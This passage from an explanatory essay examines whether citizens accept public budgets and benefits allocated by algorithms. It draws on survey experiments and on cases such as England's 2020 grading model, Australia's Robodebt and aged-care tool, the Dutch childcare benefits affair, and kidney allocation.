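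This is also a problem for the city's system, because following majority opinion is roughly what it does best. It could send each resident an explanation, as imagined earlier, but the people who lost would have at least as much reason to doubt that anyone had listened.

Werner questions the common assumption that involvement affects everyone alike. People who dislike seeing some groups dominate others seem to value a say for its own sake, while people who are comfortable with such hierarchies value it more as a way to win. For the second group, involvement does little to soften a defeat. The issue matters too. In a 2011 survey experiment in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, people's acceptance of decisions didn't generally depend on who made them, but they wanted more direct control when their core interests were at stake. A patient who needs the clinic may therefore want a vote on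 it but be content to let others choose the park benches.

Institutions can also affect how badly people lose. In a 1997 comparison of European democracies, Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory found that winners were more satisfied with democracy than losers, but the gap was smaller in countries whose institutions made the majority share power. This suggests an advantage of some computed rules, such as equal shares, which gave the southern voters in the earlier example a project of their own. A rule that leaves fewer people with nothing, whether a council or a computer applies it, might do more for losers' consent than a better hearing would.

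### How much say do people want?

People who don't want to take part might be glad to hand over budget decisions. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans would rather not think about politics. In their account, people want to be sure that decision-makers aren't out for personal gain, and they get involved mainly because they suspect that politicians are, not because they want to make decisions themselves. In the survey behind the book, about three in ten respondents agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to unelected independent experts.

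If this is right, many residents regard the council's main advantage as a chore. They monitor the councillors because they don't trust them, and software that can't take bribes would let them stop. This explanation would also account for why the Swedish participants didn't mind whether experts or politicians decided.

Michael Neblo and co-authors replied in 2010, in *Who Wants to Deliberate – and Why?*, that people may be put off by politics as it is, rather than by taking part. They asked Americans whether they would join a discussion of policy, including one with their own member of Congress, and found far more interest than *Stealth Democracy* would predict. Younger people, people on lower incomes and racial minorities were especially interested, although they tend to take less part in ordinary politics. Many people who agreed with statements in favour of stealth democracy also agreed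 with ones in favour of open debate, so agreeing with the stealth democracy statements doesn't show that someone wants to stay out of politics.

Agreeing to attend a discussion is easier than giving up an evening for it, and people like to think of themselves as active citizens, as the participants who misremembered their voting in the experiment by Salahshour and colleagues illustrate. But Neblo and co-authors also held such discussions, and people came. This matters for any city that wants to automate its budget on the grounds that hardly anyone attends the hearings. Low attendance might mean that residents don't care who decides, but it might equally mean that they have been to a hearing before and concluded that the councillors had already made up their minds.

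## How do citizens judge public decisions made by algorithms?

The Swedish experiments found that people accepted decisions by experts about as readily as decisions by politicians, but none of them tested an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), an early study that did, gave 572 people in Germany a short text about how the European Union (EU) divides its annual budget of about €160 billion, with a pie chart of the spending. As in the story of the city, the spending was the same for everyone and only the decision-maker changed. In one version of the text, EU politicians decided on the budget, as they really do. In another, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the system proposed a budget and the politicians passed it.

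### One EU budget, three decision-makers

Political scientists often divide perceived legitimacy into three parts: input legitimacy (whether citizens had a say), throughput legitimacy (the quality of the process) and output legitimacy (the results). Starke and Lünich measured all three on five-point scales, with two sets of questions about results. The table shows how the algorithm and the combination scored compared with the politicians.

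| What participants judged | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me could take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Process: it was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Results: the budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Results: I accept the decision and agree with it | −0.35 | No clear difference |

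Participants rated the algorithm below the politicians on every measure. They thought the same spending was less likely to achieve goals such as protecting the environment if an algorithm had chosen it, so they don't seem to have regarded the algorithm as just another kind of expert. Starke and Lünich had expected the algorithm to do better on results, because earlier research suggested that people consider algorithms objective.

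The politicians also scored poorly on the questions about having a say, averaging only 1.90 out of 5, and the algorithm scored even lower. People found the combination of politicians and algorithm as fair and acceptable as politicians alone, but felt they had less say. A city council that approved a computed budget might therefore avoid most complaints about fairness without making residents feel any more involved.

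The differences were modest. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 59% of whom had been through higher education. They knew the AI versions were hypothetical, and they took part in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, when few could have had much experience of AI. Because the study tested only one kind of algorithm, it can't show whether people would prefer one that worked from their own ballots.

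### Better service, less control

A later experiment found a warmer response to AI, at least when people read about its advantages. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, whom they had selected to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read three descriptions of how government might work, one about tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail. For each subject, the computer randomly chose one of five versions. In the first, people did the work. In the second, AI did some or all of it and brought clear benefits, such as processing welfare applications in days instead of weeks. The other three described the same benefits and then added a problem:

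- The government had come to depend on the AI and no longer had enough skilled staff to replace it.
- People found it very hard to challenge the AI's decisions.
- Nobody outside the company that made the AI could find out how it reached its decisions.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on seven-point scales. They rated their sense of losing control by how much they agreed with statements, for example that decisions affecting their lives "are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

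| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, with benefits | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, with benefits, but the government depends on it | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI, with benefits, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, with benefits, but nobody can see how it decides | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The second row matters most for the agency objection. People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more but also felt they were losing control. The loss of control was smaller than the gain in trust, and in the welfare case taken alone, it could have been due to chance. But a city that measured only residents' trust could miss this loss.

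The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. In the versions without AI, tax officials made careless mistakes, welfare applicants waited four to six weeks, and tired judges treated similar defendants differently. Hiring more officials might have raised trust just as much, but no version described a good service run by people.

The three versions with problems were also strongly worded. In one, the tax office had turned into "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Most people would dislike such an office whoever ran it, and Wuttke and colleagues didn't test an equally unaccountable office run by people. The large falls in trust therefore show how people react to AI that a government has introduced badly. Even then, some people preferred it to a long wait. For welfare, when the government depended on the AI or its decisions were hard to challenge, trust was not clearly lower than when officials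 took weeks to decide.

The tax version about challenging decisions also helps interpret the German result. In that version, an official still had to sign every assessment but had no time to check them and approved nearly all of them. Participants felt almost as little control as when the government depended on AI or nobody could see how it worked. The description included other problems, such as AI handling the first appeal, so the official's failure to check the assessments can't explain the whole reaction. But the reaction suggests that having politicians pass a computed budget would reassure people only as long as they believed the politicians could reject it.

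Support for AI could therefore fall as governments use more of it. When officials did the work, 45% of participants wanted the government to use more AI. After reading about the benefits, only 23% wanted more, perhaps because the government in the description was already using as much as they wanted. After reading about one of the problems, between 66% and 71% wanted less. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to expand their use of AI until the problems become obvious. The experiment didn't track participants over time, so this remains a prediction.

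### Why polls disagree

Some polls suggest much more support for AI than these experiments do. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. Two years earlier, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, only a quarter wanted AI to make important decisions about running their country.

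Support may have grown between the two polls, but they asked different questions. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reported that the later poll asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could say yes to that. The proposal would also keep some human members in parliament, whereas the 2019 question put AI in charge of important decisions. The wording can't explain everything, because British support was about a third in both years.

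In a November 2025 US poll, 41% of likely voters under 40 favoured taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49% were against (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power*, 2025). That is a lot of support for such a radical proposal, but the poll covered only younger voters, who tend to be more favourable. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* put support among Europeans aged 25 to 34 at over 60% in 2021. The American poll was also co-sponsored by an advocacy group, the Heartland Institute, which presented the results as a warning.

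In polls that distinguish between the two, AI that acts alone gets less support than AI that people supervise. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) surveyed Europeans about six kinds of public decision.

| Decision | Fully automatic | AI with human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
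| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Deciding who gets welfare, and how much | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Granting immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Granting parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Although 59% of Europeans support using AI to decide on welfare, 88% oppose leaving the decision to AI alone. The 2021 poll asked people to choose between an algorithm and a civil servant, and a third preferred the algorithm for welfare payments, though many of them may have wanted both to be involved.

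Only 21% of Europeans in the 2024 poll would trust an app to vote for them, which is roughly what an AI proxy would do. The figure was 35% among people aged 18 to 24 and 7% in the United Kingdom.

The latest American figures also show little support for letting AI decide alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults from the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, college admission or priority for a medical procedure, and around half wanted no AI in such decisions at all. That spring, YouGov (2026) found that 32% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions but only 23% had that much trust in it to make ethical ones, so some people apparently think a machine could be impartial and still lack good judgement.

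### Is it AI that people like, or politicians that they dislike?

The European pollsters think distrust of politicians explains much of the support. Oscar Jonsson, who helped lead the 2021 study, linked the result to a decades-long decline in people's belief in democracy and told CNBC that people blame politicians for it. If that is right, some respondents were mostly criticising their parliaments and might have been just as enthusiastic about replacing politicians with judges or a citizens' assembly.

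But some people who distrust politicians don't want algorithms to replace them. Pascal König studied how Germans' ideas of democracy relate to their views on AI, and found that populists appear to oppose using it in political decisions. They may want to take power from politicians and give it to the people, and an algorithm would be another authority the people don't control.

A city can't tell from high support why residents favor the system. Those who think it would set budgets well might want to keep it for decades, while those who are just angry with the council might lose interest after the next election.

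### When people expect a biased official

Some people prefer a machine because they expect officials to treat them unfairly. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested this with an invented news story in which a local government had to choose between posting a police officer at a dangerous junction and installing a red-light camera. Half the participants saw a photograph of two Black officers with the story, and the other half saw two white officers.

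According to the summary in Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, 43% of Black participants preferred the camera when the photograph showed Black officers, compared with 59% when it showed white officers. The photograph made no clear difference to white participants. The experiment included only 116 Black people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but their reasons make it more believable. A camera can issue a fine but can't search a car, and 36% of Black participants who saw white officers ranked the chance of a police search among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers.

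This is a problem for the belonging objection, which assumes that people gain standing by dealing with others in public life. Some of these participants seemed to expect to lose standing in an encounter with the police. For them, a camera that treats every driver alike might express equal standing better than an officer would.

The study also suggests why automation might be only a second-best solution. When the photograph showed Black officers, most Black participants did not prefer the camera. Keiser and Miller point out in *Police Reform* that hiring more minority officers could therefore also improve people's sense of fairness. It might even let people know that the police force includes people like them, which a camera can't do.

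A study of welfare found a clearer preference for officials from one's own group than for automation. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between two reviewers for welfare applications, randomly varying whether each was an AI or an official, and the official's race, gender and training. Black participants preferred a Black official to the AI but had no clear preference between the AI and officials of other races. Participants in general expected the AI to be more efficient but less able to make equitable decisions.

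The two results are compatible, because people who expect bias may value automation mainly when it protects them from a threatening encounter. A police officer stopping a driver can pose a threat that a welfare reviewer reading a form doesn't. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool to Limit Interactions With Police* fits this explanation. In that survey of 1,468 American adults, 83% of people who disapproved of racial profiling supported traffic cameras, compared with 61% of those who strongly approved of it. The city's budget involves no such encounter, so these experiments don't show whether residents who expect the council to neglect their district would prefer the system.

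### Would people get used to it?

The American evidence so far gives little sign that objections to algorithms fade as the technology becomes more familiar. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, but the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Nearly half of the people who used AI every day said they were worried about it.

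The average stayed stable because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The Republicans won the presidency between the two surveys, which may be part of the reason. If so, people's opinions of an algorithm could depend on who they think controls it, and a city's system could become more or less popular after an election even if its code stayed the same.

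Using a chatbot to write an email is also very different from depending on an algorithm for a school place. In the 2024 European poll, 61% didn't know that their government used AI to deliver some services. Many people may first notice such a system when it makes a mistake, or when they see news of a protest about one.

Even if people got used to the city's system, their acceptance might be little evidence that it is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people stop questioning what they deal with every day, and this applies to bad systems as well as good ones. A resident who has never known a budget hearing may be content without one, but would still have no part in deciding the budget.

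### Approval and permission

In the 2024 poll, 86.5% of Europeans said governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for such services. Most apparently don't think a good result is enough to justify the choice of method. But a favourable poll can't give the approval they want. Respondents may have thought about the question for ten seconds, and nobody has told them which rule the system would follow or who could change it. Answering a poll also doesn't authorise anyone to do anything. A referendum could authorise the city's system, as Estlund's theory allows, because residents would know they were making a decision.

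Approval can also come mostly from people who would not be harmed if the algorithm decided badly. Most respondents will never apply for parole, so a majority in favour of automating it would mostly be accepting a risk on behalf of prisoners. A majority of residents might approve of a budget system that worked well for them but kept failing one district.

Disapproval also doesn't settle whether a decision is legitimate. If a low score were enough to make a decision illegitimate, the EU's politicians would have no right to set its budget either. But attitudes still matter. Langenbach argues in *Fair governance with humans and machines* that democratic government has to respond in some way to how citizens want it to make decisions, and that people's sense of fairness affects whether they obey the law. So if most residents dislike the system, the city has a reason not to use it, even if they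 dislike it partly because they misunderstand how it works.

It would also help to know why residents like the system, since a poll would count all its supporters as satisfied, whatever their reasons. One resident might support it after studying its record. Another might support it because they have mostly given up on being heard by a council that has never answered a letter from the eastern districts.

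## What happened where governments let algorithms allocate?

No government seems to have let an algorithm allocate a whole budget the way the city did. But governments have used computed rules to set exam grades, claim debts from welfare recipients, choose which benefit claims to check and rank patients waiting for a kidney. Three of these four attempts ended in scandal. Much of the harm came from rules simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand, so the scandals aren't necessarily evidence against algorithms.

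### Grades without exams

A levels, which English pupils take at 18, largely determine who gets which university place. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the education secretary cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus. Pupils would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, so Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to estimate the results of exams that never took place.

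Teachers predicted a grade for every pupil and ranked pupils in each subject. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, and the government wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, so Ofqual built a model to bring the grades down. For each subject at each school, the model took the spread of grades from up to three previous years. It adjusted this spread if the new pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned grades in order of the teachers' ranking.

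Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. A class of 20 with similar earlier results would get two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teacher had predicted five As, the pupils ranked third, fourth and fifth would get a B. Past results are a poor guide to grades in very small classes, so the model used teachers' predictions for those. Private schools have more small classes, and more of their pupils kept a generous prediction.

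When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted, and about 3.5% were at least two grades lower. Ofqual had consulted the public in the spring and received more than 12,000 responses, but it published its detailed explanation of the model only on results day (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). A letter in a set of emails released under freedom of information law had already warned of the central problem, that the method would judge pupils on their school's past results "and not on individual merit" (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021).

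Pupils could appeal only through their school, and nobody could challenge the teacher's ranking. Pupils protested in the streets instead, and on 17 August the government gave in. Everyone received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

Using teachers' grades wasn't fair to everyone either. About 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, up from about 25% the year before, and pupils with cautious teachers now competed against pupils with generous ones. More applicants had the grades for medicine than there were places, so the government lifted its cap on medical students. The model was at least designed to account for schools predicting grades by different standards.

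Even if two As was the right number for the class, the pupil ranked third in chemistry still had a good complaint. An exam lets a pupil do better than anyone expected, but the model gave whoever was ranked third a B, regardless of what they could do. The public consultation couldn't easily have revealed this problem, because people can agree that grades should match earlier years without seeing what that means for a particular pupil.

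### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that demanded money back from people on welfare. It used no machine learning. The government calculated debts by dividing a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in the year, which the law didn't allow.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit of $550 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Someone claims the full benefit while out of work for 13 fortnights, then earns $1,600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. This person has followed the rules and owes nothing. Robodebt would divide the year's income of $20,800 by 26 and apply the average, $800, to every fortnight. Earnings of $800 reduce the benefit by $325, so the calculation would produce a debt of 13 × $325, or $4,225.

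Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but not for many who claim benefits for only part of a year, whose earnings often vary. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that averaging had been inaccurate and unlawful. The human services department had devised the scheme, and the social services minister had proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

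Between July 2015 and November 2019, the robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000. After the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement and, in 2025, to a further $475 million in compensation.

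The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices also gave evidence.

People could contest a debt, but they had to prove that the calculation was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

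Automation made a bad rule much worse. Officials had used averaging before, but they had generally checked doubtful cases with employers. Dropping those checks allowed the department to increase reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A clerk telephoning a thousand employers might have noticed that the sums were repeatedly wrong. Still, elected ministers introduced the scheme and kept it going, which counts against the view that elections protect people from bad rules.

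### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013 it introduced a model to pick out applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

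This model did learn from data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how such systems can change how they work without anyone programming the change. If officials have checked foreign parents more often, they will have found more of those parents' mistakes, and a model trained on the results may treat being foreign as a sign of error. Officials checked the applications with high scores, but weren't told what had made the scores high.

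The penalties caused most of the harm. Officials and judges read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't document a small part of their own contribution might have to repay the whole allowance. Someone who had received €12,000 and lacked proof of €500 could owe all of it. The tax authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters on thin evidence and refused to let them repay in instalments. These practices affected tens of thousands of families, and some lost their jobs or homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

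Amnesty International itself calls the risk model a small but important part of the scandal in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). Figures from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, help to show how small by comparing the odds that the tax authority would single out people of foreign descent with the odds for everyone else.

| How the tax authority singled people out | Odds in 2014, compared with other people | Odds in 2018 |
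|---|---|---|
| The risk model | 8.4 times as high | 5.7 times as high |
| CAF, a team investigating suspected organised fraud | 16.1 times as high | – |
| A finding of "intent or gross negligence" | 7.0 times as high | 5.1 times as high |
| A blacklist of suspected fraudsters | 5.3 times as high | 3.9 times as high |

We can't tell from odds like these why officials singled somebody out. But the gap was about twice as large for the investigators as for the model, so switching off the model would probably have left much of the discrimination in place. These parents seem unlikely to have had a fair hearing from officials without the model.

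In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

### Ten years of argument about kidneys

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and a formula ranks them whenever a dead donor's kidney becomes available. Surgeons can turn down a kidney that doesn't suit their patient, but they can't move the patient up the list. The current formula dates from 2014 and came out of the long dispute mentioned earlier. Stanford HAI's *Voices in the Code* introduces David Robinson's 2022 book of the same name, which follows the patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates who worked on the formula from 2004.

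An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many years of life a kidney transplant would add. If a kidney would give a 30-year-old 25 extra years and a 65-year-old eight, the younger patient would generally come first, even if the older one had waited much longer. The non-profit that runs the system presented the idea at public meetings, where people objected that it gave up on older patients. Federal officials later warned that a revised version, which matched donors and patients by age, might violate age discrimination law.

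The resulting formula was a compromise. The fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest with a transplant, according to a score based on their age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. Waiting time counts for much more in allocating most other kidneys. The designers also backdated waiting time to the start of dialysis, whereas it had previously begun when a patient joined the list. This helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had been slow to refer them. Black patients' share of transplants rose after the change.

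*Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022) quotes Robinson's remark that the surgeons and data scientists were "brutally honest about the human lives behind their work". That honesty was easier because there were obviously too few kidneys. Officials can present a budget cut as a gain in efficiency, but here every gain for one group of patients was visibly a loss for another.

The participants argued for ten years and settled on a fifth, but they couldn't show that this compromise was the right one. Nothing in the medical data makes a fifth more just than a quarter. The law had also ruled out some answers they might have chosen. Stanford HAI lists this among Robinson's lessons, along with the observation that outsiders need more than documents to take part. Robinson had read a great deal about the system, but a few minutes of conversation with people who knew it from the inside changed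 his view.

A formula also draws attention to whatever it contains. Public argument improved how the formula ranked people on the transplant list, but fewer people asked who got onto the list, and for a long time they overlooked an injustice in one of the formula's inputs. Many hospitals used a test of kidney function that adjusted the result for race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which could delay their place on the list for years. The transplant authorities didn't prohibit the adjustment until 2022.

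### A minister without decisions

In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama of Albania presented a new cabinet member, Diella, which he described as created by AI. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the contracts governments give to private companies. If Diella had done this, it would have been the closest thing yet to an algocrat.

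It hasn't happened. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people navigate the government's website, and Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026. The actor whose face and voice it uses was suing the government, saying she had agreed to their use only for the website assistant. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) found that the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

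By the autumn of 2026 the government was promising less. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the new procurement system, says that technology will support every stage but people will still make the decisions. Diella is supposed to collect a company's records from more than 40 public registers, so that businesses no longer have to, and to help draft specifications and assess bids. Rama said work to build the system was only about to begin. The timetable is unclear. In September the economy minister was aiming to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, but in October a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported the same minister as saying that its use would start "within the autumn".

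Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The investigation continues, and the suspect contracts don't include Diella's development. But the agency's staff can still take bribes even if its software can't. Rama's own figures also suggest that ordinary reforms can make procurement much more competitive. Contracts awarded without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before Diella had awarded any contracts.

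### An algorithm that nobody may overrule

The most important current example is Australia's aged care system, which gets far less attention than the virtual minister. An assessor interviews older people who want government-funded help at home and enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as using a "rules-based algorithm" to place people at different funding levels, eight of them for ongoing support. Another algorithm determines how urgent each case is.

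Since November 2025, assessors haven't been able to change the result. Guidance from May of that year had allowed them to adjust it, according to HelloCare (2025). The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry later heard the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove this power. One senator asked what the assessors were for. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended. HelloCare (2026) says the change was made without public consultation.

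The government has a defensible reason for a fixed rule, since money for aged care is limited and a single standard stops some assessors from being more generous than others. The minister also insisted that the algorithm doesn't replace what assessors contribute, and it's true that they still enter the answers. But if an assessor sees that a woman living alone can't safely get out of the bath, and thinks the tool has put her at too low a level, the assessor can't raise it. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for a review have risen nearly sixfold.

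In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The tool follows written rules, so it was opaque only because the department hadn't adequately explained how answers led to results. The department published information about the funding algorithm that month, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and letting people challenge them, and on independent auditing.

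Nobody has shown how often the tool is wrong. The department cites 22,000 live trials and more than 200,000 earlier assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool. The Ombudsman's investigation didn't test the clinical results. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The delays also had other causes. In October 2025, before assessors lost the power to overrule the tool, about 113,150 people were already waiting an average of 53.5 days for an assessment.

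*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that a bill to restore the assessors' power passed the Senate although the governing party voted against it. By late October, the law still did not give them that power. The government prefers a narrower review for exceptional cases, which it expects to start in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms.

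Disability funding may go the same way. Parliament passed new laws for the national disability insurance scheme in 2026. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) objected that nobody had yet validated the algorithm the government plans to use to set people's funding.

### Would a better rule have answered the complaint?

Robodebt lacked legitimacy for the ordinary reason that officials broke the law. Parliament had already authorised the government to recover real overpayments, and software that used each person's actual fortnightly earnings could have found them.

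The case of the English pupils supports the critics more strongly. Even if the model had predicted most grades correctly, the pupil ranked third could still have asked for a reason based on their own work in chemistry. This is the same legitimacy objection as in the earlier example, where a clinic turned a patient away because of what similar patients had done. It doesn't apply to calculation as such, since hardly anyone minds when a computer adds up a pupil's marks and compares the total with a grade boundary.

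The most useful comparison on agency is between kidneys and aged care. Both systems ration scarce care with a formula that leaves professionals little room to disagree. The people affected by the kidney formula had ten years to argue about it, and they changed it. Older Australians lost a safeguard promised in the official guidance, apparently without being asked. They would still have a grievance if the aged-care tool turned out to be accurate. The two cases therefore support the demand that citizens help make the rule, but they give little support to the stronger claim that care shouldn't be allocated by a rule.

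The Dutch affair bears most directly on belonging. Even if foreign nationality had predicted mistakes on the forms, parents would have been right to resent a state that treated their nationality as grounds for suspicion, because it gave them a lower standing than their neighbours. A more accurate model wouldn't have changed that. But investigators also treated nationality as grounds for suspicion without the model, and using a rule that ignored it could have been more respectful to the parents than what the officials did.

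The pupils got redress in four days, while Robodebt ran for more than four years despite all the tribunal decisions against it. One likely reason is that the pupils all got their results on the same morning and could see that thousands of others had the same complaint. Welfare recipients opened their letters alone, and many must have assumed that they had made a mistake. The city's budget would be more like results day, since everyone in the eastern districts would learn on the same afternoon that they weren't getting a clinic, but a system that quietly set each patient's place in the clinic's queue would be more like Robodebt.

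## Which decisions can be automated, and how can citizens keep control?

The strongest reply to the objections from legitimacy, agency and belonging is that allocating public money by algorithm would be another form of delegation. Democracies already leave most decisions to officials, central banks and formulas, so a city that wanted to use the software and keep its council would have plenty of precedents. American Social Security pensions have risen automatically with consumer prices since 1975, and hardly anyone thinks that having a computer calculate the increase stops citizens from governing themselves.

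### What makes delegation acceptable

The reply is stronger because some existing delegation works badly. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) uses American air pollution as an example. Congress set the broad aims of the Clean Air Act, such as reducing pollution and improving public health. The Environmental Protection Agency fills in the details, which means deciding how much economic damage a gain in health is worth, and its regulators mostly do this out of public view. Industry groups can influence them more easily than the poorer residents of "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted area in Louisiana, can. Once a regulation exists, the reasons for it are often hard to recover, which makes it hard to tell whether they still hold.

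Bad delegation doesn't justify more of it, though. People have reason to accept a delegate if an elected body authorised it, set its limits and can take the power back, and if they can find out the reasons for its decisions and appeal to someone who can change them. The pension formula does well on all of these conditions. Congress passed it and can amend it, anyone can check the arithmetic against published prices, and a pensioner who gets the wrong amount can appeal.

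Other algorithms can meet the same conditions, but with more difficulty. A council knows what it is authorising when it approves a fixed formula, but if it approves a model that the supplier retrains every few months, next year's budget may come from a system the council never considered. Reliable reasons are also harder to obtain. Hofweber and colleagues warn that when a single large model explains a decision, the explanation may not be what determined the result. Finally, a legislature can summon a central banker, who may decide more carefully for that reason, but it can't usefully question software, so the officials who chose the software have to understand it well enough to answer for it.

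Hofweber and colleagues propose a system that would model each group of stakeholders separately and combine their preferences using a published rule. Choosing that rule would be an explicit choice of values. Suppose ten districts of equal size need ten power plants between them. One plant would cause a district 1 unit of harm, but ten would cause it 20. In a majority vote, nine districts could outvote the tenth and put all the plants there, although putting one in each district would halve the total harm. A rule that weighted preferences by the harm each district would suffer would put one in each.

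The system would only make a recommendation. A human regulator would decide, and might have to publish a justification for departing from the recommendation. This keeps someone answerable, but a regulator who has to explain only departures has a good reason to go along with the system. Requiring an explanation for every decision would reduce that incentive. Nobody has yet built such a system for regulators.

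### Four steps of an allocation

Whether a city can safely delegate its budgeting depends on which part it delegates. Allocation involves four steps, which the city could give to different people.

| Step | What it means for the city's budget | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aims | Deciding that shorter waits, green space and access to books matter | Residents and the council |
| Setting the weights | Deciding how much green space is worth a shorter wait | Residents and the council |
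| Applying the rule | Working out which division of the $12 million best serves the aims | Software |
| Handling exceptions | Changing a result that goes wrong in a way the rule didn't anticipate | Someone with the power to overrule the software |

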